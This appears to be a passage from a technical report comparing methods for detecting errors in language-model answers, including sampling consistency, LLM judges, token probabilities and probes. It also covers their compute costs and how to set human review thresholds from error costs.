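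With stronger models, sampling was right in most of the disagreements. On GPT-4o's wrong PopQA answers, the best judge and the best sampling score disagreed 52% of the time, and 70% of those disagreements were about confabulations. A confabulation is by definition an error that the sampling score flags, so in each of these cases the judge must have accepted a wrong answer that sampling caught. These cases make up more than a third of GPT-4o's errors on PopQA, and the same calculation gives about 40% for Gemini's TriviaQA answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Chauhan interprets the GPT-4o result differently, as the clearest evidence that judges add something.

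Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors more directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They drew 15 samples for each wrong answer and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
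|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The result for semantic entropy follows from its definition, since an error the model repeats in every sample can't have high entropy. The other rows are more informative because they show that repeated errors were harder for every method to detect, including probes that read the model's internal states. But using a second model's internal states helped.

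The second model can come from the same company as the first. For science answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the second model's capability mattered more than whether it came from a different family. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself had an AUROC of 0.825 on repeated errors. Reading the answers with Qwen2.5-72B raised this to 0.869, and reading them with Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.874. A 3-billion-parameter model from either family did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-7B.

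### Mistakes that models share

Language models learn from overlapping text, so a model used as a judge may share the misconception it is supposed to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

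Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, even when the models came from different companies. They also used some models' answers as the key for grading others. The models used as judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested a pool of 15 leading models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

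Some of these figures probably make the models look more alike than they are. Multiple-choice questions often include one tempting wrong option, which would attract people too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, but even excellent forecasters all err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

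Tan and colleagues found much less overlap on open questions. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating one. This test is stricter because the second model had to give the same wrong answer in every sample, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only cases where both models were already wrong.

A judge's usefulness depends on how often it would get the same questions wrong as the generator, and how often it would then give the same wrong answer. If a strong judge would get 40% of the generator's missed questions wrong, and would give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it would accept about 24% of the generator's errors. If a judge no stronger than the generator would get 80% of them wrong, with the same 60% agreement, it would accept about 48%. Using a judge from a different vendor may lower the 60%, but using a more knowledgeable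 judge lowers the share of questions it gets wrong, and probably by more.

Using the same model to answer and to grade matters less when the error doesn't come from the model's own beliefs. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted errors that GPT, Grok and Gemini models could pick up while answering from documents, then had each model judge all the answers. The models judged their own answers about as well (an average F1 of 84.4%) as the others' (83.4%).

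Different kinds of judge can also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a decision model, even when the LLMs were set to high effort. The judges may have made some of these errors because they all read a grading criterion more literally than the human raters did, not because they lacked knowledge.

### Questions that nobody can answer

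The lowest AUROCs in Chauhan's study come from unanswerable questions, such as how many people dreamed about a horse last night. Chauhan counts a reply as right if it admits uncertainty, which a program checks by looking for phrases such as "I don't know". Only 7.2% of Llama's replies passed, 9.4% of GPT-4o's and 12.0% of Gemini's. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and P(True) fell to 0.331.

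Chauhan's explanation is that a model invents an answer and repeats it confidently, and the judge has the same gap in its knowledge. All three kinds of score must then fail "by construction". This may well happen, but the study doesn't establish it for the two larger models. For them, Chauhan measured repetition by exact match, which gave every reply a score of 0 because no sample was identical to the original. The threshold then classified every reply as "same answer each time". For Llama, Chauhan used a better measure of agreement, which classified 65% of replies that way.

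The marking is also rough, because a sensible reply such as "historians disagree about this" contains none of the listed phrases and would probably count as a confident fabrication. GPT-4o's AUROCs depend on how the scores rank the 47 replies that passed.

Models recognise many more of these questions when the prompt lets them label a question as flawed. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, told 18 models to answer each question, label it as flawed or admit that it was beyond their ability. On a test that took its flawed questions from SelfAware, GPT-4o identified them with an F1 of 78.2%, which means it caught at least 64% of them even if its precision was perfect. A judge prompt that first asks whether the question has an answer would therefore probably catch many of the replies that Chauhan's scores missed.

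Models are worse at reporting that an answerable question is too hard for them than at identifying flawed questions. On the same test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% for identifying flawed questions and 29.0% for recognising its own limits. On mathematics, the version of Qwen3-235B without long reasoning scored 84.8% for recognising its limits, while the reasoning version scored zero. Ren and colleagues suggest that training on hard problems teaches a model to expect a solution, so when it fails to find one, it labels the question flawed.

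A model's internal states may contain a little more information than its outputs. Chauhan trained probes on Llama's trivia answers and tested them on the unanswerable questions. A probe on the last layer did no better than guessing, but one on an earlier layer reached an AUROC of 0.63, which is still too weak to rely on.

### Variation without error

An uncertainty-based score can also raise a false alarm when a question has several good answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why with a formula. Let p be the distribution of the model's answers and p* the distribution of true answers. Then:

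Total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first term, an entropy, is the uncertainty in the question itself. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth. If only one answer is right, the first term is zero and the second is −log of the probability the model gives that answer. A model whose samples vary widely can't be giving any answer a high probability, including the right one, so variation reliably indicates a problem.

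Suppose a question can have more than one right answer, and a model gives each of two answers half the time. If both are equally valid, the model's divergence from the true distribution of answers is zero. If only one is right, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The samples look the same in both cases, and Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from the distribution of the model's answers can distinguish them.

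They tested this on MAQA and AmbigQA, two sets of questions with several valid answers, and used Wikipedia to estimate how common each answer should be. For a request to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, for example, Elsa accounts for 67% of the mentions and Anna for 33%. The table shows, for six models, how well three scores ranked questions by how far the model diverged from these frequencies. As with AUROC, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

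| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

The test behind these poor results for uncertainty-based scores measures something most users don't care about. A trust score for a single answer only has to indicate whether that answer is acceptable. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time is nearly always right, but its divergence is 0.89 because it almost never mentions Anna.

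*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses ordinary correctness labels and finds a smaller but still serious problem. It has 539 questions, each in three versions. One version has a single answer, another accepts any of several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third leaves out information the model would need. The table shows prediction rejection ratios averaged over five models, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The last column mixes the single-answer versions with those that leave out information.

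| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | Some unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 scores in the study got worse when a question had several valid answers or was unclear. When several answers were valid, the models divided their probability among them, so right answers looked uncertain. When a question was unclear, the models rarely asked what it meant and instead stuck to one interpretation, so their answers looked certain. Stated confidence had the same problem on average, although it held up well for GPT-4.1, the strongest of the five models.

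A score could account for ambiguity if it could detect it. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a question is ambiguous and used its output alongside six uncertainty measures. One test question was how many levels the video game Pac-Man has. The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the level after which the game gets no harder. With semantic entropy alone, the estimated chance of an error was 73.8%. With the ambiguity signal, it fell to 0.0%, and the model's answer was acceptable. For the number of lines in a sonnet, which has one answer, the estimate was 1.2%.

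For Qwen3-14B, the signal raised semantic entropy's prediction rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. With all six measures combined, the gains were only about 0.02 to 0.03.

Ambiguity may not explain all of this improvement. The predictor's confidence score for ambiguity was only slightly higher for the Pac-Man question (0.53) than for the sonnet question (0.44). On TriviaQA, using the predictor's output raised the weakest measure from 0.204 to 0.568, but it was 0.196 with the actual ambiguity labels. The predictor takes uncertainty measures as its input, so its output probably includes some general information about errors. On AmbigQA, the actual labels raised semantic entropy from 0.421 to 0.471, which is a better estimate of how much knowing about ambiguity helps.

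Open-ended writing has even more acceptable variation. If a company asks a model for five replies to an angry customer, the tone, order and wording will differ, and these differences aren't mistakes. But if the promised refund period is five days in three replies and ten in the other two, the difference matters. A useful score would compare only the claims that can be wrong, such as the refund period. Chauhan proposes sorting long texts claim by claim in this way, but hasn't tested it.

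### Whether sampling gets less useful as models improve

Better models may make fewer random mistakes, leaving mostly repeated errors that sampling can't detect. Tan and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

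The share of errors that repeat across samples can have a large effect on a sampling score's AUROC. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.9 on errors that vary and 0.45 on errors that repeat. If 20% of a model's errors repeat, the overall AUROC is 0.81. If 60% repeat, it is 0.63. The difference was similar in Chauhan's study, where the best sampling score for TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.810 for Llama and 0.653 for GPT-4o.

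However, every kind of score got worse there. The best scores of the three kinds ranged from 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama and from 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o, and judges declined more than sampling did. On PopQA, sampling did better with the stronger models, scoring 0.774 for GPT-4o and 0.787 for Gemini, compared with 0.666 for Llama. PopQA includes questions about many obscure people, and even a good model may have to guess the answers.

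Marking errors could also account for much of the fall on TriviaQA. Chauhan's program accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer, so it rejected correct answers that were worded differently. It marked 59% of Llama's answers and 80% of GPT-4o's as correct. If it rejected one correct answer in ten, about 16% of Llama's supposed errors and 46% of GPT-4o's would actually be correct. A score with a true AUROC of 0.85 for both models would then appear to have an AUROC of 0.79 for Llama and 0.69 for GPT-4o.

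Some of sampling's weakness comes from comparing the answers poorly, which can be fixed. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found that NLI models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". Embeddings erred in the other direction, giving a similarity of 0.91 to answers that contradicted each other. Hoche and colleagues trained a small model to compare answers in the context of the question. It improved existing sampling scores in 120 of 126 tests, and the best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier method.

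Sampling will probably catch a smaller share of a better model's errors on well-known facts, but these studies give no good reason to expect it to stop working. They also don't show that judges will replace it, since judging is harder too when the generator's knowledge nearly matches the judge's. Both studies used old models, and the share of repeated errors could be quite different in current ones. A team can measure this share by drawing ten new samples for each known error in its graded set and counting how often all ten repeat the error.

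### What outside evidence can catch

Scores computed from outputs depend on what a model has learned or on the text in its prompt. If a supplier changed its price last week, every model may still give the old one, so scores based on repeated answers or a judge's confidence can miss the error. A program that checks the price against the supplier's current list will find the error.

In tests by Ou and colleagues, most trust scores did little better than guessing on Python programs. A unit test checks directly whether a program returns the right result, so it doesn't require an estimate of the model's confidence. Similarly, a program can check whether the lines of an invoice add up to the total. But these checks catch only the errors someone thought to test for. Checking the total, for example, won't reveal that the model misread the invoice number.

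Retrieved documents can supply missing facts, but giving them to a model does not check its answer. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that three models gave the same wrong answer to an average of 5.9% of medical questions when they worked from memory and 6.5% when they used a standard retrieval system. The retrieved text may not have contained the answer, or the models may have misread it in the same way.

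Checking an answer against a document works best when the document is separate from the source the model used. If the model took a price from an outdated list, a judge that reads the same list will confirm that price.

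## How much accuracy extra model calls buy

BSDetector makes seven extra model calls for each output, while a judge usually makes one, so part of sampling methods' lead in tests may come from the additional calls. For reasoning models, there is good evidence that one extra answer is worth generating and that further ones add much less. There is little evidence on how sampling compares with a strong judge at the same price.

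### Calls, tokens and delay

The number of calls is a poor guide to cost, because providers charge by the token, and usually charge several times more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. The table below uses an invented example. The prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 100. A judge and each self-reflection step write 100 tokens each, and each BSDetector sample includes 200 tokens of reasoning. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The reasoning model writes 5,000 tokens before its answer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar average, 5,284 output tokens per attempt, on graduate-level science questions.

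| Method | Extra calls | Extra input tokens | Extra output tokens | Cost in judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 0 | 0 | About 5 | 0.02 |
| One judge call | 1 | 1,100 | 100 | 1 |
| Ten short samples | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 |
| BSDetector | 7 | 7,300 | 1,700 | 10 |
| One more answer from a reasoning model | 1 | 1,000 | 5,100 | 17 |
| Seven more answers from a reasoning model | 7 | 7,000 | 35,700 | 116 |

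BSDetector uses as much compute here as ten judge calls because its samples include reasoning. A single extra answer from a reasoning model uses even more. But if the judge is also a reasoning model and writes thousands of tokens before its verdict, a judge call uses about as much compute as an extra answer.

Samples don't depend on each other or on the original answer, so a system can request them all at the same time as the answer and wait only for the slowest. A judge can't start until there is an answer to read, and BSDetector's two self-reflection questions must also wait for the answer and then run one after the other. Sampling alone can therefore be faster even when it costs more, as long as the provider's limit on tokens per minute allows that many calls at once.

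Cleanlab suggests showing users the answer immediately and adding the trust score when it is ready. This works for a warning label, but not for a system that has to block a bad answer before anyone sees it.

### What a second answer adds

Del and colleagues measured how error detection improves with each extra answer from a reasoning model. They tested three open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science and technical subjects, and six in a group they call humanities, which includes law and business. Most questions were multiple choice. Each model answered every question ten times, using up to 60,000 tokens per answer, and stated its confidence each time. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of these answers at random to estimate how well errors could be detected with only one, two, five or eight answers per question.

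Suppose a model gives K answers to a question and n of them are the most common answer. Let c₁ to c_n be the confidences it stated with those n answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The three scores are:

Average stated confidence = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_n) / n

Agreement = n / K

Combined score = (average stated confidence + agreement) / 2

The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models and the tasks in each group.

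| Score | Answers | Mathematics | Science and technical | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

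In all three groups, the combined score from two answers beats either of its parts computed from eight answers. Going from one stated confidence to the combined score with two answers adds 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in each of the other groups. Six more answers add only 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere, so the second answer provides roughly three quarters of the total gain.

Probability is one reason two answers give much of the gain in accuracy. Suppose a model would repeat its current answer only half the time. One extra sample has a 50% chance of producing a different answer, two have a 75% chance of producing at least one, and three have an 87.5% chance, so each sample adds half as much as the one before.

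The two signals also make up for each other's weaknesses. With two answers, agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, so it can't rank the many questions on which both answers match, but stated confidence can. If both answers match and the model is 95% confident in each, the combined score is 0.975. If they differ, it is 0.725. In practice, the score sorts outputs first by whether the answers match and then by confidence. This probably explains why Del and colleagues got nearly the same AUROC across a wide range of weights. Results dropped only when they gave one of the signals almost no weight.

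Del and colleagues found that the rankings by agreement and by stated confidence became more similar as they sampled more answers. Combining the two signals therefore helps most when there are few samples, which is also when it takes the least compute.

Law is an exception, because agreement among eight answers reached an AUROC of 0.668, slightly above the 0.654 for the combined score with two. The models' stated confidence was barely better than chance there, at 0.574 for one answer and 0.594 for eight, while agreement between two answers reached 0.614. A team working on contracts might therefore have reason to pay for more samples. Eight samples of one signal also narrowly beat two samples of both signals combined on AIME and GPQA Diamond.

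The large gain in mathematics deserves some caution because a third of that average comes from AIME, a set of 60 competition problems. Taking the most common of eight answers from gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer on about 98% of them, so its AUROC there depends on roughly one error. Without AIME, moving from one stated confidence to two combined answers raises the mathematics AUROC from 0.737 to 0.816, a gain of 0.079, which is close to the gain in the other subjects. Agreement among eight answers would then score 0.742, hardly better than a single stated confidence.

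Sampling extra answers can also improve the output itself. Del and colleagues always scored the most common answer, and on AIME its accuracy rose from 81% with one answer to 87% with eight. A judge that only accepts or rejects an answer doesn't provide this benefit, and neither does sampling when the output to be scored is fixed, such as a summary somebody has already sent. Matching answers is much easier for multiple-choice letters than for summaries, so the results may not carry over to free text.

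### Getting the same information from one answer

Sampling estimates how a model's probability is spread over possible answers. If a provider makes token probabilities available, a team can sometimes estimate this spread from a single answer.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, look only at the first token of the answer that carries content. If a model asked for the capital of Australia divides its probability between the first tokens of "Canberra" and "Sydney", it is unsure before it has written a word. Their score is

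First-token confidence = 1 − H / log 100

where H is the entropy of the 100 most likely tokens at that position. The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

The test of first-token confidence used 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. First-token confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten extra samples and 0.700 for stated confidence. Its lead over agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six model-dataset pairs, so the two are best regarded as tied. But first-token confidence needed only about one eleventh as much generation as agreement did, and adding the ten samples to it raised the AUROC by only 0.021.

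This is a strong argument against drawing extra samples when a small model gives short factual answers, but it applies less well elsewhere. If an answer begins "The invoice total is", its first token contains no information about the amount. A reasoning model's answer is usually fixed by the end of its chain of steps, so the first token after the chain will probably look certain even when another chain would have led to a different answer.

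*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) uses every token in the answer. At each step, the method adds up the probabilities of tokens that mean nearly the same thing, such as "TV" and "television", and then multiplies the totals. This reduces the penalty for a model that is sure of a fact but unsure how to word it. On Google search questions, the method's average AUROC over six models was 0.794, compared with 0.753 for the plain probability of the answer. Cao and colleagues report results comparable to the best sampling methods, but the method needs token probabilities and the model's token embeddings, which closed models typically don't provide.

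Teams that run their own model can also use the probes described in *ShED-HD* (2025), which predict from the hidden states of one answer whether its semantic entropy would be high. The probes need repeated samples only for training.

Signals that take little compute may be especially useful when reviewers can tolerate very few false alarms. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) compares methods on seven datasets. When false alarms were limited to 1 to 3% of correct outputs, most of the leading methods on the datasets with clear differences used token probabilities or trained combinations of signals. Token probabilities also helped when all the sampled answers agreed. On six of the seven datasets, token-level uncertainty in these cases was typically higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

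### Cheaper settings for TLM

Customers of Cleanlab's hosted TLM can choose among five presets, which Cleanlab lists with these defaults:

| Preset | Candidate answers | Samples to check consistency | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| High | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| Medium (default) | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Low | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| Base | 1 | 0 | A cheaper version, for existing answers |

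With the base preset, TLM is a simpler grader because it scores an existing answer without drawing any samples. The two highest presets generate several candidate answers and return the one with the highest score. Cleanlab's documentation is inconsistent about whether these presets also improve trust scores. Both use as many consistency samples as the medium preset, so a team that only wants to score existing answers probably gains nothing from them.

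Cleanlab advises customers to start with the default preset and then try cheaper ones on their own data. It says the low and base presets still catch most errors, but doesn't give figures for how many they miss. BSDetector improved modestly when its samples doubled from five to ten, which suggests that halving samples from eight to four may not reduce accuracy much. A team that changes its preset should also choose a new threshold, because Cleanlab warns that the same score can mean different things under different presets.

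Scoring a large model's answers with a small model saves more. In *TLM Lite*, Goh (2024) had GPT-4o mini score GPT-4o's answers on the same five datasets as Cleanlab's 2024 question-answering test. Together, the two tests show the effect of changing the scoring model, the number of calls or both. The last column assumes that a team releases the 800 highest-scoring answers out of 1,000 from TriviaQA.

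| Method for scoring GPT-4o's answers | Mean AUROC | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| One judging call to GPT-4o mini | 0.567 | 90 |
| One judging call to GPT-4o | 0.590 | 88 |
| TLM with GPT-4o mini | 0.726 | 62 |
| TLM with GPT-4o | 0.767 | 42 |

Replacing one call with TLM raised the mean AUROC by 0.16 to 0.18, while replacing the small model with the large one raised it by only 0.02 to 0.04. At the time, OpenAI charged well over ten times as much per token for GPT-4o as for GPT-4o mini. TLM with the small model may therefore have cost about the same as one call to the large model, but it detected errors much better.

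This is the closest Cleanlab has come to comparing many cheap calls with one expensive call. It doesn't settle the question, because GPT-4o was judging its own answers and the models are more than two years old.

### Spending more only on doubtful outputs

A team can draw more answers for some questions than for others. For example, it could draw two answers, stop if they match, and draw six more if they don't. If the first two match on 80% of questions, the average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 answers per question instead of eight.

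In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) apply this idea to semantic entropy. Their method estimates entropy more accurately from a few samples and draws more samples for harder prompts. They report that it reaches the same AUROC as the standard method with 59% as many samples, or about six instead of ten.

Adaptive sampling does not always cost less than taking a small fixed number of samples. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) examines two methods that stop sampling once they reach a confidence threshold. One of them, DSC, used about 15 samples per question at its cheapest setting. Always taking two answers from a reasoning model would cost far less.

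The additional samples help rank the doubtful outputs against each other, which is useful if reviewers can check only some of them. If reviewers will check every output on which the first two answers differ, drawing six more is a waste. An error that the model repeats will usually pass the comparison of the first two answers, so it never gets the extra samples, which would probably have repeated it anyway.

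In a cascade, a cheap grader scores every answer and passes only the least certain ones to a strong judge. For the 2,675 answers that Liu and colleagues checked, running the Decider on all of them and gpt-6-sol on the least certain 20% would cost about $2.28, compared with $10.97 for gpt-6-sol alone.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested such a cascade on a related task, choosing the better of two responses. Their first grader was a small trained model that also estimates how unfamiliar each pair is, and their strong judge was DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on two benchmarks.

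| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, least certain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, least certain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| About 10% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| About 25% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| About 43% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Sending the uncertain pairs to the judge always worked better than sending the same number at random. On RewardBench, the cascade got most of the judge's benefit with fewer than half the calls. On RM-Bench, where the cascade's first grader was much weaker, the cascade was six points behind the judge. Sending 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge took 55% of the time needed to send all of them, partly because the judge spent longer on hard cases.

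The main danger of a cascade is that the simpler grader will confidently approve a bad output, so the strong judge never sees it. Rao and Callison-Burch provide some evidence on how much this matters. They gave three LLM judges 84 cases in which the Decider was confidently wrong. The judges repeated the error in 218 of their 252 verdicts, while their usual error rates would predict about 121. Skipping the judge in these cases would therefore lose little accuracy, but only because the judge would rarely have helped.

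### Tests with equal budgets

Del and colleagues also had each model read its own chain of reasoning and rate the answer in a separate pass, so their results allow a rough comparison between a judge and a second answer. Each adds one run of the same model, though the runs may differ in length.

In mathematics, the best of three judge prompts had an AUROC of 0.738, while two answers with the combined score reached 0.842. On the physics, health and GPQA questions used to test the judges, the judge reached 0.764 and the combined score 0.796. This second gap may not be real, because the same way of asking for stated confidence scored about 0.03 higher in the judge comparison than in the main experiment on those subjects, a difference as large as the gap. The combined score also had the advantage of including stated confidence, while the judge's rating was used alone. Averaging the judge's rating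 with the confidence stated in the original answer would have been a fairer test.

Gupta and colleagues matched token use more carefully. Their verifier rewrites an answer as a series of steps, has LLM judges examine them, and then either certifies the answer or does not. On 100 GPQA questions, it used an average of 44,761 tokens per question, about as many as eight ordinary attempts. They compared it with a rule that accepts an answer only when enough of eight attempts agree.

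| Method | Share of answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every first answer | 100% | 56.3% |
| Agreement among eight attempts | 35% | 82.9% |
| Step-by-step judging | 35% | 87.6% |

Judging came out 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the 95% interval runs from 8.2 points behind to 18.5 points ahead, so the test is too small to show which is better. The comparison also depends on how tokens are counted. The judges read far more text than they write, and if input tokens count as much as output tokens, the same budget covers 19 attempts instead of eight. Gupta and colleagues did not test the simpler and more common alternative, a single judge call, with a matched budget.

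*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) offers some indirect support for sampling. In its tests on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, repeated sampling gave correct final answers more often than methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work, when both used the same number of tokens. However, the tests did not measure how well a score detects errors. Small models are also poor critics of their own work, so a strong outside judge could do much better.

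None of these studies compares TLM, or a similar score from a small model, with a strong independent judge at the same cost per output, but a team can run that comparison on its own graded set. For a reasoning model, it is sensible to include a score based on two answers with stated confidence, which gives most of the benefit of eight. Where token probabilities are available, a score that needs no extra calls is also worth testing.

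Prices are falling for all of these options. If the price of a given level of capability fell 13-fold in a year, a score that costs 10 cents today would cost less than 1 cent, and a 1-cent judge call would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The score would still cost ten times as much as the judge call, but the difference would matter less to a company whose main expense is the people who check the outputs.

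## Turning a score into a decision where errors are costly

A company that uses a trust score has to decide which outputs people should check before it acts on them. Suppose a review costs R, an error that gets through costs L, and reviewers catch a share r of the errors they see. If an output has a chance p of being wrong, releasing it unchecked costs pL on average. Reviewing it costs R, plus (1 − r)pL for the errors that reviewers miss. Review is cheaper when R + (1 − r)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to:

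p > R / (rL)

With R at $5, L at $500 and reviewers who catch every error, the limit is 1%. If the scores are calibrated, the company should review every output that scores below 0.99. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the limit rises to 2%, because each review is worth less. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1970 and 2001 on setting thresholds from costs, but its experiments fix a tolerable loss of accuracy instead.

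The loss from an error, L, usually differs from one output to the next. If a wrong amount would cost $50 on one invoice and $50,000 on another, the highest acceptable error probabilities are 10% and 0.01%. A score of 0.95, read as a 5% chance of error, is therefore high enough to pay the first invoice but not the second. A team with a fixed review budget should rank outputs by expected loss, p × L, where p is the probability of error, rather than by the score alone.

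### What a better score is worth

This example uses assumed figures. A model produces 10,000 outputs, 3% of them wrong, and people can review 500. The 500 outputs selected using score A include 60% of the errors, while the 500 selected using score B include 45%. Reviewers catch every error in the outputs they review.

| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 180 | 135 |
| Correct outputs reviewed | 320 | 365 |
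| Errors released | 120 | 165 |
| Error rate of released outputs | 1.3% | 1.7% |

Score A needs six more model calls per output than score B, or 60,000 more calls in total. At $0.001 a call, they cost $60, which is $1.33 for each of the 45 additional errors caught. At $0.05 a call, they cost $3,000, or $67 per additional error. If an error costs $500, the extra calls save money at either price and break even at about $0.37 a call. If an error costs $1, they lose money even at $0.001 a call.

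The company could also spend the money on reviewers. At $5 a review, $60 pays for 12 more reviews, too few to catch 45 errors. But $3,000 pays for 600, which would catch 45 errors with score B if 7.5% of the next 600 outputs were wrong. That is quite possible, since 27% of the first 500 were. When calls are expensive, a simpler score with more reviews can catch as many errors as a better score.

Most of the reviewed outputs are correct with either score, which is normal when errors are rare and isn't a failure of the score. The 120 errors that are released even with score A are a more serious problem. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, the released outputs are still worth reviewing on average, because their error rate is above 1%. The company should keep reviewing outputs in ranked order until the chance of an error falls to 1%, which could take many more than 500 reviews.

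### Cleanlab's claim about reviewing 1 to 5%

AUROC alone can't support Goh and Mueller's claim that teams can review 1 to 5% of cases and automate the rest accurately, but their published accuracy figures for the same four datasets allow a direct test. The table uses the best of the five models on each dataset and assumes a perfect trust score, one that ranks every wrong output ahead of every right one for review.

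| Dataset | Outputs with an error | Error rate of the rest after reviewing 5% | Review needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data tables | 23% | 19% | 22% |
| Insurance claims | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| Financial entities | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| Personal data | 54% | 52% | 54% |

No trust score could make the claim true for whole documents on these datasets. Some of the errors may come from a faulty answer key, especially for the insurance claims, but a newer test produced similar results. On Interfaze's *Structured Output Benchmark (SOB) Leaderboard*, the top-ranked model, GPT-5.4, got 79.8% of values right but only 46.9% of records completely right.

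The claim is more plausible for single fields. The best models got 2.1% of the fields wrong in the personal data and 3.6% in the data tables, so with a perfect score, reviewers could find all of those errors by checking 5% of the fields. But the errors in the personal data are spread over 54% of the documents, so reviewers would still have to open more than half of the documents to correct them all.

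The claim could also hold for an easier task. In the assumed example above, only 3% of outputs are wrong, and using score A to choose 5% of them for review leaves the other 95% automated at 98.7% accuracy. Whether that counts as accurate depends on how serious an error is. A team should measure its own model's error rate before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

### Turning scores into probabilities

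The review rule compares the chance of an error with a fixed limit, so it works only with calibrated scores. If outputs that score 0.99 are wrong 5% of the time, a company that releases them without review will lose an average of $25 on each to save the $5 cost of a review.

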